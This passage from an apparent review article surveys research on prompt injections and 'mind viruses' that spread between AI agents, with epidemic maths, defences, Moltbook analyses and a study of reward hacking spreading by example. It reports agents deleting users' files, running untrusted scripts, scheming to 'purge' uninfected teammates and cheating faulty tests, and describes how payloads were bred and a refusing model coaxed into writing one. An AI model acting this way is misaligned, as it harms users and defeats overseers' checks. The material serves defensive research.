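The models also differed from those that customers use. In the email and file cases, the attacker and the victim were internal models based on GPT-5.4-mini. In the Slack case, the victim was GPT-5.5, and another GPT-5.5 running in OpenAI's coding harness found the attack. The Slack case is therefore the most relevant to real deployments, although all the tool calls were simulated. *Prompt injection научилась размножаться через письма, файлы и комментарии к коду* (Antipov, 2026) adds that payloads got into code comments and that OpenAI keeps its experiments with attacking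 models in its most tightly protected research clusters.

The disclosure is good evidence that ordinary automated search can find self-replicating payloads for fairly recent models. OpenAI didn't report how many attempts the search took or how often the payloads worked, so we can't tell from the disclosure whether they would keep spreading.

### A bias hidden in a number

A payload can be hard to filter if it never mentions what the attacker wants. *Thought Virus* (Weckbecker, Müller and colleagues, 2026) tested an effect called subliminal prompting, whose cause is not fully understood. Instructions to love a certain number can shift a model's answers to unrelated questions, for instance toward naming lions as its favorite animal.

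The researchers first tried all 1,000 three-digit numbers on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, and picked the ten that most increased its preference for a given animal. They then set up a chain of six agents, in which each agent wrote to the next. The first agent's system prompt contained one of the ten numbers and asked it to spread its love of that number. The other five had ordinary instructions. Afterwards, the researchers asked each agent for its favorite animal 200 times, and they repeated the whole conversation 20 times. They discarded the conversations that mentioned the animal, which were under 1% of the total.

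Talking about any number can change the answers, so the researchers also ran the test with ten random numbers. The table shows how many times more often agents named the animal after conversations about the selected numbers than after conversations about random ones.

| Animal | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 | Agent 4 | Agent 5 | Agent 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lion | 20.2 | 6.3 | 5.0 | 3.3 | 2.0 | 2.1 |
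| Panda | 6.3 | 1.7 | 1.4 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| Elephant | 1.5 | 1.7 | 1.4 | 1.2 | 1.1 | 1.2 |

The effect fades along the chain. At the sixth agent, it was still statistically significant for three of the ten animals. The paper reports an increase of up to 7.2 times there, but this compares the best of the ten selected numbers with the average of the random ones. When averages are compared, the largest increase is 2.1 times. Results on Llama 3.1 8B were similar, and sending the conversation back up the chain made no significant difference.

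The researchers then tested whether numbers could make agents less truthful, using three agents and 684 multiple-choice questions about common misconceptions. The third agent answered 73.8% correctly after conversations about "deceitful" numbers and 74.2% after conversations about "truthful" ones, a difference of about three questions. Its accuracy was 78.7% with neutral instructions and no conversation, so talking about a number lowered accuracy far more than the choice of number did. The subtitle of *Thought Virus* earlier referred to "viral misalignment", but the ICML 2026 conference version refers to "subliminal biases", which fits these results better.

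This method would be hard for an attacker to use. It can't carry an instruction to steal a file, and in these tests it required control of the first agent's system prompt. The link between a number and an animal is also specific to one model, so a different model in the chain could pass on the number without picking up the bias. Weckbecker and colleagues argue that the method gets past filters and survives rephrasing, because the messages contain no malicious request and don't need exact wording. That is plausible, but a person reading the messages would probably find it odd that several agents showed a preference for the same number.

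### When an infection grows

The earlier formula for the reproduction number, R = kp, assumed that every agent an infected one contacts is vulnerable. If only a share s of the agents is susceptible, it becomes

R = k × s × p

Suppose an infected agent contacts five others (k = 5) and infects each susceptible one with probability p = 0.55. If all of them are susceptible, R is 5 × 1 × 0.55 = 2.75, and the fifth generation has about 157 new infections for each original one. If only 30% are susceptible, R is about 0.83, and the outbreak ends after about six infections, counting the original one.

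The threshold is s = 1/(5 × 0.55), or about 36%, so a defender in this example could stop the growth by protecting about 64% of the agents. Epidemiologists use the same calculation to work out how many people need a vaccine.

If each hop succeeds with probability 0.55, an attacker reaches a particular agent three hops away with probability 0.55³, or about 17%. Four independent attempts would raise this to about 52%. But if each agent on the route also has only a 30% chance of being susceptible, a single attempt succeeds about 0.4% of the time, and repeating it won't help when one of the agents is immune.

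#### What the formula leaves out

The calculation assumes that each contact is with a new agent, that infections are independent, that susceptible agents are spread evenly, and that the tenth copy works as well as the first. Real networks depart from all of these assumptions to some degree.

Growth slows once few uninfected agents are left, and p falls with each hop if the copies get worse, as the hidden bias did.

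A worm can spread more easily when vulnerable agents mostly write to each other. Suppose 30 of 100 firms run a vulnerable model on all their agents, and the other 70 run it on none. The average susceptible share is 30%, which gives an R of 0.83, too low for the worm to keep spreading. But agents mostly write to colleagues, so R is close to 2.75 inside each vulnerable firm. The worm would infect most of the agents in any vulnerable firm it entered, though it would spread poorly between firms.

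Time matters too, because k counts only the contacts an agent makes while it is infected. Gu and colleagues include this in their model of Agent Smith. In each round, half the agents send an image and half receive one. An infected sender infects its partner with probability β, and an infected agent recovers with probability γ, for example because newer images push the harmful one out of its album. If x is the infected share of the population, it changes at the rate

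βx(1 − x)/2 − γx

The first term is the new infections and the second is the recoveries. An infected agent stays infected for 1/γ rounds on average and sends an image in half of them. It therefore makes 1/(2γ) infectious contacts, which gives R = β/(2γ). With β = 0.55 and γ = 0.1, that is five contacts and R = 2.75, as in the example above. The infected share of agents then settles at 1 − 1/R, or about 64%, because recovered agents can be reinfected.

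Gu and colleagues conclude that a defense will stop the spread if it keeps the infection probability β at or below twice the recovery rate γ. In the example, this means raising γ from 10% to 27.5% per round or cutting β from 0.55 to 0.2. They leave open how to build such a defense. Resetting agents often or clearing old memories raises γ, while a payload in an instruction file lowers it.

#### What current models imply for R

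OpenAI's recent models fail far less than 55% of the time. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) gives that model a failure rate of 2.87% on indirect attacks. If this were the infection probability, an infected agent would have to contact about 35 others for R to reach 1. At GPT-6 Astra's failure rate of 0.21%, it would have to contact about 480. Few agents write to that many others in a day, though one that sends a company newsletter might.

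These figures are averages over many different attacks, whereas a worm would carry the one that works best. Successful attacks in Dziemian and colleagues' contest worked again at least half the time on the same Claude and GPT models, so p for a well-chosen payload could be ten or a hundred times the average. But the payload would have to get itself copied as well as achieve the attacker's goal, and do both for users with different requests and tools. Although R depends on p more than on anything else, no published test has measured p for a self-replicating payload on the newest models under these conditions.

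### Labels and other defenses

Message tagging is the simplest defense designed for this attack. The harness adds the sender's name to each agent's message before passing it to the next agent, so the receiving model can tell it came from another agent and not from the user. Lee and Tiwari found that tagging alone reduced the attack success rate by only 5%. This isn't surprising, because agents also obey instructions in emails that are clearly labeled as emails.

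Tagging did much better in combination with other measures. Lee and Tiwari tried five that researchers had developed for ordinary injections:

- wrapping outside text in explicit markers
- enclosing the user's request in a random sequence of characters
- repeating the user's request around the previous agent's message
- telling the agent never to change the user's instructions
- marking the words of other agents' messages with a special symbol

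None of the defenses worked well alone. Marking words with a symbol stopped every attack at first, but a small change to the payload's formatting raised the attack success rate to 76%. Marking plus tagging let no attacks through. Tagging plus an instruction never to change the user's request let through 3%, and tagging plus repeating the request let through 16%.

The zero may be misleading, since marking alone also scored zero until the researchers adapted their attack to it. They wrote all their payloads by hand and warn that an automated search might get past tagging. Nasr and colleagues' results with other defenses suggest that it would. Even then, tags would still be somewhat useful because ordinary software can act on them. For example, a harness could block any message tagged as coming from another agent from triggering a payment, however the model interprets the message.

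Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues (2025) tested a different approach in *Multi-Agent Security Tax*. They simulated a group of agents with a shared goal, one of which an attacker had compromised, and saw malicious instructions spread over several hops. As a "vaccine", they gave the agents false memories of having received a malicious request and handled it safely. They also tried general safety instructions. Both defenses reduced the spread, but the agents tended to cooperate less well, presumably because they also refused some legitimate requests from other agents. A company would have to weigh this constant loss of cooperation against the risk of an attack.

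A worm's outgoing message has to resemble the message that infected the agent, so a filter can look for worms by comparing the two, without interpreting their content. Cohen and colleagues' filter caught every worm in their main tests and wrongly flagged 1.5% of harmless messages. At that rate, an assistant that handles 200 messages a day would have about three false alarms daily. OpenAI's email example would be harder to catch this way, because ordinary replies also quote the original message in full.

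The more dependable option is to restrict what agents can send each other. Cross recommends that the harness check each agent's output against a fixed structure before it enters another agent's prompt. An agent that reads invoices might pass on only a supplier number, a date and an amount, none of which can hold a paragraph of instructions. The attacker could still falsify the amount, but the payload would not reach the next agent. This doesn't work for agents that need to discuss a problem in free text, and such discussion is often the reason for having several agents. For them, Cross suggests requiring human approval for bulk messages and for changes that overwrite shared repositories. Single messages to known colleagues would still go unchecked, so this would do more to slow a worm than to stop an attacker who needs only three hops.

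## Mind viruses: goals that spread by persuasion

To spread a mind virus, an agent has to persuade others, not just copy text as it would with a self-replicating injection. In the main study of such viruses, published on August 10, 2026, Papadopoulos and colleagues built mind viruses and tried to spread them through a small coding team, a long chain of brief meetings, and a private copy of a social network for agents.

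### The coding team and the chain

The coding team had six agents, which took tasks from a shared list and had 30 turns each. They could send one another private messages, and each kept its own memory file. The researchers infected one agent by writing the mind virus into its system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before anything else. An outsider sending a hostile email would start from a much weaker position, so the experiment tests whether an idea spreads within a team, not whether an attacker could introduce it.

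In one layout, the infected agent could message all five teammates. In the other, it could message only one, which could message the rest, so the idea needed two hops to reach most of the team.

The chain imitates a large network in which agents meet briefly and then forget. Two agents take ten turns each and can exchange messages, then the harness wipes their contexts. Only their files survive, including an ordinary memory file and an editable file of persistent instructions called SOUL.md. The design follows OpenClaw, and by default SOUL.md starts with OpenClaw's standard text, which includes advice to treat the user's data with care.

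Infected agents meet new agents at the next hop. A successful virus would soon require thousands of meetings, so the researchers fixed the number per hop, usually at 20, and divided the meetings among the infected agents. The share of new agents infected at each hop estimates p, the infection probability in the formula for R.

Because of this design, a virus can survive many hops even if it infects few of the agents it meets, so its infection rate is a better guide to the danger than the length of the chain. With 20 meetings per hop, a virus that infects only 10% of the agents it meets has an 88% chance of infecting at least one at each hop, and a 27% chance of lasting ten hops. In a real network where each agent meets five others, the same virus would have an R of 0.5 and die out.

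### How the researchers judged infection

An agent that chats about whales with an infected teammate may just be polite, so Papadopoulos and colleagues looked at what each member of the coding team chose to remember. At the end of a run, the harness warned each agent that its context was about to disappear and gave it one more turn to save what mattered. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then scored the memory file from 0 to 3, and only a 3 counted as infection. In the whale test, retelling a story from the infected agent scored 1, while a 3 required the agent to go further on its own, for instance by designing a conservation tool.

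The researchers also tried scoring the whole conversation, which gave noisy results, and questioning the agents afterward, which confused some models.

The scoring was strict, but the setup made it easier for the virus to spread. The uninfected agents had instructions to write down teammates' ideas and a warning that they might be shut down, with only their notes surviving. Agents with ordinary instructions would probably record less of what an infected teammate said.

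In the chain, a model checked whether the new agent's files contained the virus and would lead the agent to pass it on when it next ran. For beliefs, the researchers also asked the agent indirect questions and scored its answers from 0 to 2. To test for a belief in Chinese dominance, for example, they asked for help arguing against a friend who thought China was superior.

### Breeding a payload and what it costs

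It is hard to guess which wording will spread, so the researchers bred their payloads by trial and error. In the coding team, the search worked like this:

1. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a first set of candidates.
2. Each candidate went through four runs with the full team. Its fitness was the average score of the agents it was meant to infect, with a penalty if it closely resembled a better candidate.
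3. Kimi K2.5, an open model, saw the candidates and their scores and wrote altered versions.
4. The cycle repeated, typically for nine generations.

The researchers used Kimi for the rewriting because Claude models refused to do it.

The search in the chain started with nine candidates. In each generation, the researchers kept the best three and had Kimi write three new versions of each, usually for up to 14 generations. They tested every candidate over two hops with three meetings per hop. A 14-generation search therefore involved about 126 candidates, up to 756 meetings and some 15,000 agent turns. The researchers then tested promising payloads over five hops, usually with 20 meetings per hop, which added 2,000 turns per payload.

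The paper doesn't give the number of candidates per generation for the coding team. If it was also nine, one search took 324 runs and about 58,000 turns. At one cent per turn, the earlier estimate for a query, the chain search would cost about $170 and the coding search about $580. The real cost could be several times higher, because a turn can include more than one model call and the agents' contexts grow long. The attacker would also have to pay for the judging and rewriting.

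Papadopoulos and colleagues call this relatively expensive, but a criminal group could afford it. The greater obstacle is that a search may find nothing. They tried to evolve a payload that would make agents give away secrets. It had some success on Gemini 3 Flash but failed completely on Claude Haiku 4.5, even after multiple attempts. Harmful beliefs also always failed on Haiku in the coding team.

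The search also had weaknesses that a determined attacker could fix. It scored each candidate in the chain by its best run instead of its average, so luck played a large part. A payload that infects 30% of the agents it reaches has about a 43% chance of getting through both hops in at least one run. Many candidates that scored very well in the short test lost their message over longer chains.

The search also failed to find a payload that would get Haiku to delete a user's files. The researchers then had Claude Code revise a single payload, reading the transcripts of each attempt. Claude normally refuses such work, but they got Opus 4.6 to do it, and it found a payload that spread. The earlier failure therefore came from the search, not from any firm resistance in Haiku. The same could be true of the failed attempt to steal secrets, but the researchers don't report trying Claude Code on it.

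### Harmless and harmful beliefs in the team

The researchers tested two mostly benign beliefs, a love of whales and concern for the welfare of AI systems. They also tested two harmful ones, that AI should dominate humans and that one country should dominate the world. The belief about one country had separate versions for China, the United States and Germany.

The benign beliefs generally spread on every model, except that DeepSeek V3.2 failed to write to its memory in the AI welfare test. The belief in AI supremacy spread on DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen 3.5 32B and Gemini 3 Flash, but not on Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5.4. Payloads bred in the layout where all agents could talk to each other did poorly when they had to spread through an agent in the middle, because they usually infected that agent but it then failed to infect the others.

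Even a benign belief can keep agents from doing a lot of the user's work. In one run, a team of Haiku agents began writing code to translate whale calls and planned to contact whale researchers, but couldn't because they had no email.

The harmful beliefs produced more alarming behavior but seldom serious damage. In 20 runs of the AI supremacy virus on Gemini 3 Flash, the agents sent commands to outside services in only one, the run in which they probed their cloud server. They much more often wrote scripts to keep the virus in place or help it spread. They also commonly discussed isolating or "purging" teammates that had not joined, sometimes in conversations between two agents that had both started without the virus.

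### How an idea changes as it spreads

When the researchers moved the payloads from the coding team to the chain, the AI supremacy and German dominance viruses failed to infect even the first new agent. The whale virus lasted only a few hops. The other three survived ten hops, but the agents carrying them showed little sign of the original belief when questioned.

The researchers then evolved new payloads in the chain itself. Some kept their message largely intact over many hops, while others lost it but kept spreading just as well. One virus began as a call for AI rights and became a general practice of treating other minds as real. Another began as a message about American dominance and became a note that agents depend on the Linux computers they run on.

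This drift had two main causes. Agents tended not to overwrite their default instructions, so they merged the new belief with the old advice about being helpful. Each agent also retold the idea in its own words and tended to change it into something the next agent was more likely to accept. This drift works against an attacker, since the parts an agent would reject are likely to disappear first.

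The evolutionary search countered drift by producing payloads with instructions to copy them exactly. Papadopoulos and colleagues compare them to a quine, a computer program that prints its own source code. If each agent copies the text word for word, a poor summary at one hop can't distort what the next agent receives. Gemini 3 Flash often complied with requests to replace its whole instruction file with such a payload. Haiku complied less readily, and the belief viruses that spread on it relied on extra files that agents shared word for word.

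### Actions and the value of the instruction file

An attacker would usually care more about what an agent does than about what it believes. The researchers bred four payloads that made agents take an action as well as pass on the virus. One created a file advertising a cryptocurrency, another secretly changed how the agent saved code, a third deleted files from a user's home directory, and the last ran an installation script from an unknown source.

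All four payloads spread on both Haiku and Gemini 3 Flash, with steady infection rates after a small drop at the second hop. Each payload gave the agent a reason to think the action was useful. The deletion payload claimed that a previous user had left a shared machine in a mess. The Hacker News' *AI "Mind Viruses" Can Spread Between Agents Through Persistent Prompt Files* (2026) describes a run in which Haiku agents deleted credentials and a code project for this reason, although their default instructions told them to respect the user's files. The installation payload achieved its goal less often than it spread, because some agents read the script before running it.

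How well an action virus spread depended heavily on where the infected agent had stored it. The table shows what happened when infected agents met new ones.

| Where the virus was | Share of meetings | New agent infected | Infected agent failed to spread it | New agent failed to adopt it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction file, placed there by the researchers | – | 61% | 1% | 38% |
| Instruction file, written there by the agent | 88% | 55% | 23% | 22% |
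| Other files only | 12% | 17% | 68% | 14% |

For the virus to grow, an infected agent would have to meet about two new agents if the virus was in its instruction file (1/0.55), but about six if it was only in other files (1/0.17). Most of the gap comes from agents that never made a proper attempt to pass the virus on. Agents that did try succeeded about 71% of the time with the virus in the instruction file and 55% with it elsewhere. An agent often overlooks or dismisses a payload in another file because the payload isn't in its instructions when it starts running.

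However, the agents chose where to store the virus. Those that kept it out of their instructions may have already been less convinced by it, which would make the instruction file look more important than it is. Preventing agents from editing the file would still be a sensible precaution, though it would inconvenience users who want their agents to update their own instructions. It would be less effective against beliefs, since the AI welfare virus spread just as well through other files.

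### Which agents caught the viruses

Resistance to a harmful belief didn't guarantee resistance to a harmful action. The table compares four models that the researchers tested on both.

| Model | AI supremacy in the coding team | Action viruses in the chain |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | Infected | Infected |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Not infected | Infected |
| GPT-5.4 | Not infected | About as susceptible as Haiku |
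| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Not infected | Not infected |

Haiku and GPT-5.4 rejected a call for machines to dominate humans but could accept a destructive task that looked like housekeeping. Coding agents showed a similar weakness when they followed the documentation's instructions to install packages from untrusted servers.

Sonnet 4.6 refused the action viruses even when the researchers put them in its own instruction file. It typically removed the text and warned the other agent. Gemini 3.1 Pro was also very resistant, but less so when its instruction file was nearly empty. Both models objected to self-replication itself, and the researchers couldn't breed even a harmless action virus that worked on Sonnet. Exact copying therefore puts the attacker at a disadvantage, because these models recognize an open request to replicate.

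GPT-5.4's susceptibility is a reason not to assume that more capable models are safer. The researchers bred the action payloads on Haiku, so an attacker who bred them on GPT-5.4 might succeed more often against that model than these results suggest.

Agents with no defined role were easier to infect than agents with work to do. Work helped mostly by distracting infected agents, which focused on their project files and failed to mention the virus. A vivid personality did not protect agents in this way, and one playing a pirate installed the attacker's software in character. Agents were much more suspicious when their prompt told them they were on a social network.

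### A short warning

The most effective defense was one paragraph at the end of the agent's instruction file. It warned the agent that some agents carry ideas designed to spread, and instructed it to refuse any request to both do something and pass it on. A model wrote the paragraph in one attempt, and nobody refined it.

With this warning, none of the four action viruses spread. In many cases, the protected agent persuaded the infected one to remove the virus from its instructions. A protected agent can therefore reduce R both by not catching the virus and by curing agents that have it.

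The researchers then used Kimi to evolve payloads that would spread on Haiku despite the warning. Kimi had access to the full conversations, which showed what the payloads had to overcome. After 15 generations and more than 150 payloads, none had spread beyond one hop. A few agents carried out the action but refused to pass on the payload. The best new version of the cryptocurrency payload, which asked for replication much more subtly, infected about 5% of the agents exposed to it. For infections to grow, each infected agent would have to contact more than 20 new agents, even if every later hop worked as well as the first.

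This is strong evidence that the warning works against the kind of payload the search produces, and weaker evidence that it works against others. The search nearly always wrote explicit instructions to replicate, which is what the warning describes. The warning might not help against an idea that agents pass on without being asked, or a jailbreak that makes an agent ignore its system prompt. The search was also too small to rule out modest success rates. If it tested each payload in three first meetings, as usual, it would miss a payload with a 5% infection rate about 86% of the time.

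The paper also doesn't report how much legitimate work the warning blocks. A project manager's agent might reasonably tell another agent to adopt a new file format and inform the rest of the team, and an agent that followed the warning literally would refuse. The "vaccine" of false memories in *Multi-Agent Security Tax* made agents less cooperative, and this warning could do the same. A company could reduce the problem by listing the senders whose instructions its agents may pass on.

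### Failure on a simulated social network

Papadopoulos and colleagues also built Clawstagram, a local imitation of Moltbook, and had six agents fill it with posts. For a virus to spread there, a new agent had to read an infected post and save the virus to its files, then include it in a later post. In between, the researchers wiped the agent's context and moved the network forward by two hours. If the later post carried the virus, they showed it to another agent.

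Posts bred to carry the virus infected a first agent, but none led to the infection of a second, even when the agents had nearly empty instruction files and the only thing requested was a harmless text file. Agents trusted posts less than direct messages, and other posts also took up their attention. Agents that did repost the virus diluted it. In one case, a simple welcome ritual became a philosophical essay about being a process that mentioned the practical steps only in passing.

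The only attack that partly succeeded added a traditional computer virus. The researchers changed the installation script so that it overwrote the agent's instruction file with an infected one. The agent then didn't have to copy anything accurately, only write a post that persuaded the next agent to run the script. This worked about 60% of the time on Gemini 3 Flash and 5% on GPT-5.4, but not on Haiku. The researchers tested only one hop, but because the script copies the instructions perfectly, the attack should in principle work equally well at the next.

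The simulation differed from a real network in ways that could make a virus either harder or easier to spread. Its few agents had a narrow range of interests, and an agent that recognized the same names after two hours might have seen little point in posting again. But the ranking system guaranteed that each new agent would see the infected post. The researchers think a virus would be harder to spread on the real Moltbook, and they found no clear case of lasting spread between agents when they reviewed its posts.

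### Consciousness, resonance and nodes

Many of the payloads share an odd style, whatever their subject. They mention resonance and echoes, describe the agent as a node in a network, or appeal to its interest in preserving its memories. The researchers call this style a "viral persona" and wanted to know whether it helps a virus spread or just reflects how models write such texts.

Kimi wrote new payloads without any evolution, in response to both the original request and a more neutral one that left out words such as "soul" and any mention of wiped contexts. The table shows how many payloads contained each theme.

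| Theme | New, neutral request | New, original request | Evolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consciousness and persistence | 53% | 96% | 99% |
| Protocols and order | 99% | 85% | 93% |
| Science-fiction "nodes" | 85% | 86% | 79% |
| Made-up technical language | 75% | 36% | 45% |
| Resonance and echoes | 23% | 29% | 22% |
| A coming convergence | 45% | 50% | 14% |

Evolution mostly didn't make these themes more common, as it should have if they made viruses fitter, and talk of convergence became much rarer. The theme of consciousness and persistence was in 96% of payloads before evolution began, so it had almost no room to grow. Much of its popularity came from the request itself, and it is also a natural subject for agents that lose their memories between meetings. Five other models used many of the same themes when asked to write mind viruses, although Llama 3.3 70B used them much less.

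Removing the themes tests their effect more directly. In the coding team, payloads rewritten without the themes spread less well, especially the harmful ones. The rewriting itself caused some of this drop, since rewritten versions that kept two themes also spread less well, though the drop was usually smaller. Results in the chain were mixed. Most belief viruses did worse without the themes, but the one about American dominance did better. Among the action viruses, the cryptocurrency payload became much less infectious on Gemini 3 Flash, while the installation payload became more infectious on Haiku.

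The researchers also measured how the internal activity of two open models, Gemma 3 27B and Qwen 3.5 32B, differed between payloads with the themes and plain versions of the same payloads. When they added that difference to the activity of an agent with an ordinary hobby, such as cooking, the agent became considerably more likely to message other agents. Models may associate this style with spreading a message. But the themed payloads may also have urged agents more strongly to spread the idea, in which case the effect would have little to do with resonance or consciousness.

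The themes probably help somewhat, particularly by making a harmful belief sound more appealing, but a virus can spread without them. A filter for words like "resonance" would catch many of these payloads but miss the plain request to tidy up a shared machine.

### Is the risk really limited?

Papadopoulos and colleagues conclude that mind viruses are a real but currently limited risk. The chain is good evidence of a real risk for idle agents that can edit their own instructions and run on a susceptible model. Whether the risk is limited depends on how far the results apply outside these experiments.

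The artificial settings mostly made spread easier. Agents in the chain started with little to do and a partner already connected, and they could talk for ten turns. Real agents usually have a task to do, and many can't edit their system prompts. Real networks also mix models. If half the agents were as resistant as Sonnet 4.6, each infected agent would need about four new contacts, instead of two, to keep the goal spreading.

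Other limits suggest that the experiments understate the risk. The infected agents had few tools and little time, whereas a real agent might have email, a company chat account and months to use them. For the search, the researchers relied on a model's ideas about what a mind virus should look like and gave the model no collection of proven jailbreaks. They acknowledge that a more targeted method might succeed where theirs failed, and Claude Code's success with the deletion payload suggests that they are right.

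Most of the experiments used Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5, which the researchers chose for their speed and relatively high susceptibility. Neither is among the strongest models of late 2026. Sonnet's resistance is encouraging, but the results on GPT-5.4 show that developers can't count on every new model being resistant. The claim that mind viruses transfer poorly is also based on payloads that the researchers didn't optimize for several models at once.

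In early reactions reported by 吕 (2026) in *Anthropic发布论文预警，智能体悄悄聊天就能传播病毒*, Elon Musk called the phenomenon unavoidable and the AI blogger Rohan Paul compared it to a computer worm written in ordinary language, but neither presented a new experiment. The closest independent support is the earlier *ClawWorm* attack, but it didn't test the warning or the spread of beliefs, so those results still need replication.

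*Personality Self-Replicators* (2026), an essay that predates the study, gives a reason to expect the danger to grow. It points out that a few text files define an agent like OpenClaw, so such an agent can replicate much more easily than a whole language model can. The essay doesn't consider this a likely threat to human survival, but it argues that replicating agents could be as hard to shut down as computer viruses, and that evolution could make the problem escalate quickly.

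Papadopoulos and colleagues found a small sign of such evolution. They ran the four action viruses for 20 hops and deleted everything except the instruction file between meetings. All four survived. Changes to two of them mostly died out, but the cryptocurrency and installation payloads accumulated changes. Some of the resulting versions infected more agents than the originals did. Successful changes included softer language and a list of the agents that had already passed the virus on.

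The researchers tested each version in 50 meetings, which leaves a margin of error of up to about 14 percentage points. The best of several versions will also often look better by luck. The deletion virus, the most destructive of the four, changed little. The experiment therefore provides modest evidence that a mind virus can become more infectious without an attacker's help, and no evidence that one would become more harmful.

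## Spread between AI systems outside engineered attacks

Researchers developed the payloads for Morris II, Prompt Infection and the mind viruses, and released them only in test systems. Moltbook, the social network for AI agents, made it possible to observe whether such content would spread among agents that members of the public had set up.

Moltbook opened on January 28, 2026 and worked much like Reddit, with agents posting, commenting and voting in topic-based communities. The agents typically ran in OpenClaw, which prompted them every few hours to read the site and decide whether to post. OpenClaw also let them run commands and install skills on their owners' computers, so a post that persuaded an agent to act could lead to real damage.

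### Attempts on Moltbook

*When Agents Talk* (10a Labs, 2026) classified 228,684 posts from Moltbook's first 17 days and judged 18.28% of them harmful. Most of these were only insulting or manipulative. The openly malicious ones, such as attempts to steal credentials or get agents to run commands, made up 1.48%. *The Moltbook Observatory Archive* (Gautam, Olstad and colleagues, 2026) searched 2.6 million posts from 78 days for typical injection phrases and flagged 9,247, or 0.35%. A phrase search can also flag posts that only discuss attacks, and it misses attacks that use new wording.

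These counts don't show whether any agent obeyed. Papadopoulos and colleagues looked for signs of that in an archive of about 1.4 million posts up to March 18:

1. They removed posts about one cryptocurrency token, which had been the subject of a long spam campaign. This halved the archive.
2. They searched the rest for language typical of a mind virus, such as requests to repost a message or edit an instruction file. About 35,000 posts matched.
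3. Claude Sonnet 4.6 read these and picked out about 2,000 real attempts to spread something, by about 400 authors.
4. They looked for other posts that shared a link, an unusual name or a ten-word sequence with one of these attempts, or that had a similar overall meaning.

In nearly every cluster of posts that the last step produced, one agent or a handful had written most of the posts, and the other agents stopped posting soon after those main posters did. The clusters had at first looked like successful spread.

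The most prominent example was an invitation to a community called m/askmoltys. It asked agents to post there, attach the invitation to all their future posts, and save this rule in their memory. Seven accounts that posted in sync, probably all run by one person, wrote the great majority of the posts. Some other agents complied, but there was no sign that the invitation spread from them to further agents. Activity died out without the seven accounts, so the reproduction number (the average number of new agents each complying agent spread the invitation to) was evidently below 1.

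The one partial exception was Crustafarianism, a crustacean-themed religion for agents. One agent wrote most of the posts, but others kept posting briefly after it slowed down. The religion came with an installation command that overwrote an agent's instruction file, the same method that partly worked on the simulated social network. Other agents wrote fewer than ten of the posts containing the command. Crustafarianism was popular with people online, so some owners may have told their agents to join.

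Papadopoulos and colleagues conclude that there was "likely" no successful mind virus on Moltbook. They call their study light, and it would have missed a payload that spread through comments, or one that agents saved to their files and acted on elsewhere. The study is better evidence against a large outbreak, which would have left thousands of similar posts by unconnected authors.

Yee and Koh (2026), in *Benchmarking Emergent Coordination in Large-Scale LLM Populations*, found 10,323 "cascades" on Moltbook, but they counted any phrase of two to five words that at least two agents used, so many may be coincidences or common slang. Only six cascades involved behavior. They also found that an agent became more likely to adopt a phrase after seeing it a few times, but that each further exposure added less. In their second statistical model, every extra exposure is associated with a lower rate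 of adoption, which is hard to reconcile with the first result.

### Agents or their owners?

A post that looks like the work of an infected agent may have come from the agent's owner. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) cites a finding by the security company Wiz that about 17,000 people owned Moltbook's 1.5 million registered agents, an average of 88 each. People could also post directly through an agent's account. If one owner tells 20 agents to repost a message, the archive will appear to show 20 infections.

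Li tried to distinguish autonomous posting from human-influenced posting by its timing. OpenClaw wakes agents on a schedule, so an agent left alone should post at regular intervals, while an owner who steps in makes the intervals irregular. Li divided the standard deviation of each account's intervals by their average. Of 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, Li classed the 15.3% that scored below 0.5 as autonomous and the 54.8% that scored above 1 as human-influenced. The rest were unclear. None of the six viral phenomena that Li traced began with a clearly autonomous account.

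This method can detect an owner who intervenes by hand, but not one who wrote the agent's instructions in advance. It would probably count the seven m/askmoltys accounts as autonomous because they posted so regularly. Li's broader conclusion, that people drove most of what made Moltbook famous, still fits the other evidence, such as the spam campaigns 10a Labs documented, which reached about 5,000 posts in one minute.

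Moltbook also gave agents little opportunity to persuade each other. Li found that 93.8% of comments were direct replies to a post, with no further discussion below them. In the chain experiments, by contrast, an infected agent had ten turns to persuade its partner.

### Cheating that spreads by example

Behavior can also pass between agents when nobody asks them to spread it. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied this in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Reward hacking means getting a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that every correct solution failed. Under the instructions, agents were not allowed to tailor code to the tests and had to report a task they couldn't complete.

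Most of the experiments used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, which cheated only 7% of the time when it worked alone. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of each member's code, where code that had passed the tests was labeled "accepted". Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. This comparison probably exaggerates the effect, because teams with only honest work on record may have had problems that were harder to cheat on.

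A later experiment avoided this weakness by giving agents prepared records that differed only in the number of accepted cheats. The table shows how many agents then cheated.

| Model | No accepted cheats | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

Luna's cheating rate was already 44% with no cheats in view because the instructions said that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. In another experiment without that sentence, 6% of agents with an empty record cheated. A careless instruction can therefore lead some agents to cheat, and others can then copy their example.

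Rejecting a cheat didn't reliably stop other agents from copying it. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 34% of the agents that then saw them in the record cheated too. But Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test all 84 times it saw an accepted cheat. This may not hold for other Claude models or other tasks. Vaid cites a study in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

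#### Networks of 256 agents

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent could see the latest code of six neighbors. Each network included one planted cheater and 64 planted honest agents. On one problem, the share of the remaining agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. The cheating rate was 44% among agents with at least one cheating neighbor and 2% among those with none.

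Most of the early cheaters must have started without seeing the planted cheater's code. They made up 11% of the 191 other agents in each network, or about 21 agents, and the planted cheater had only about six neighbors. Seeing teammates fail may have led some of them to cheat. In a separate test, 14% of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail, and none did after seeing an empty record. On a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents in the networks cheated, so the planted cheater wasn't enough by itself to make others cheat.

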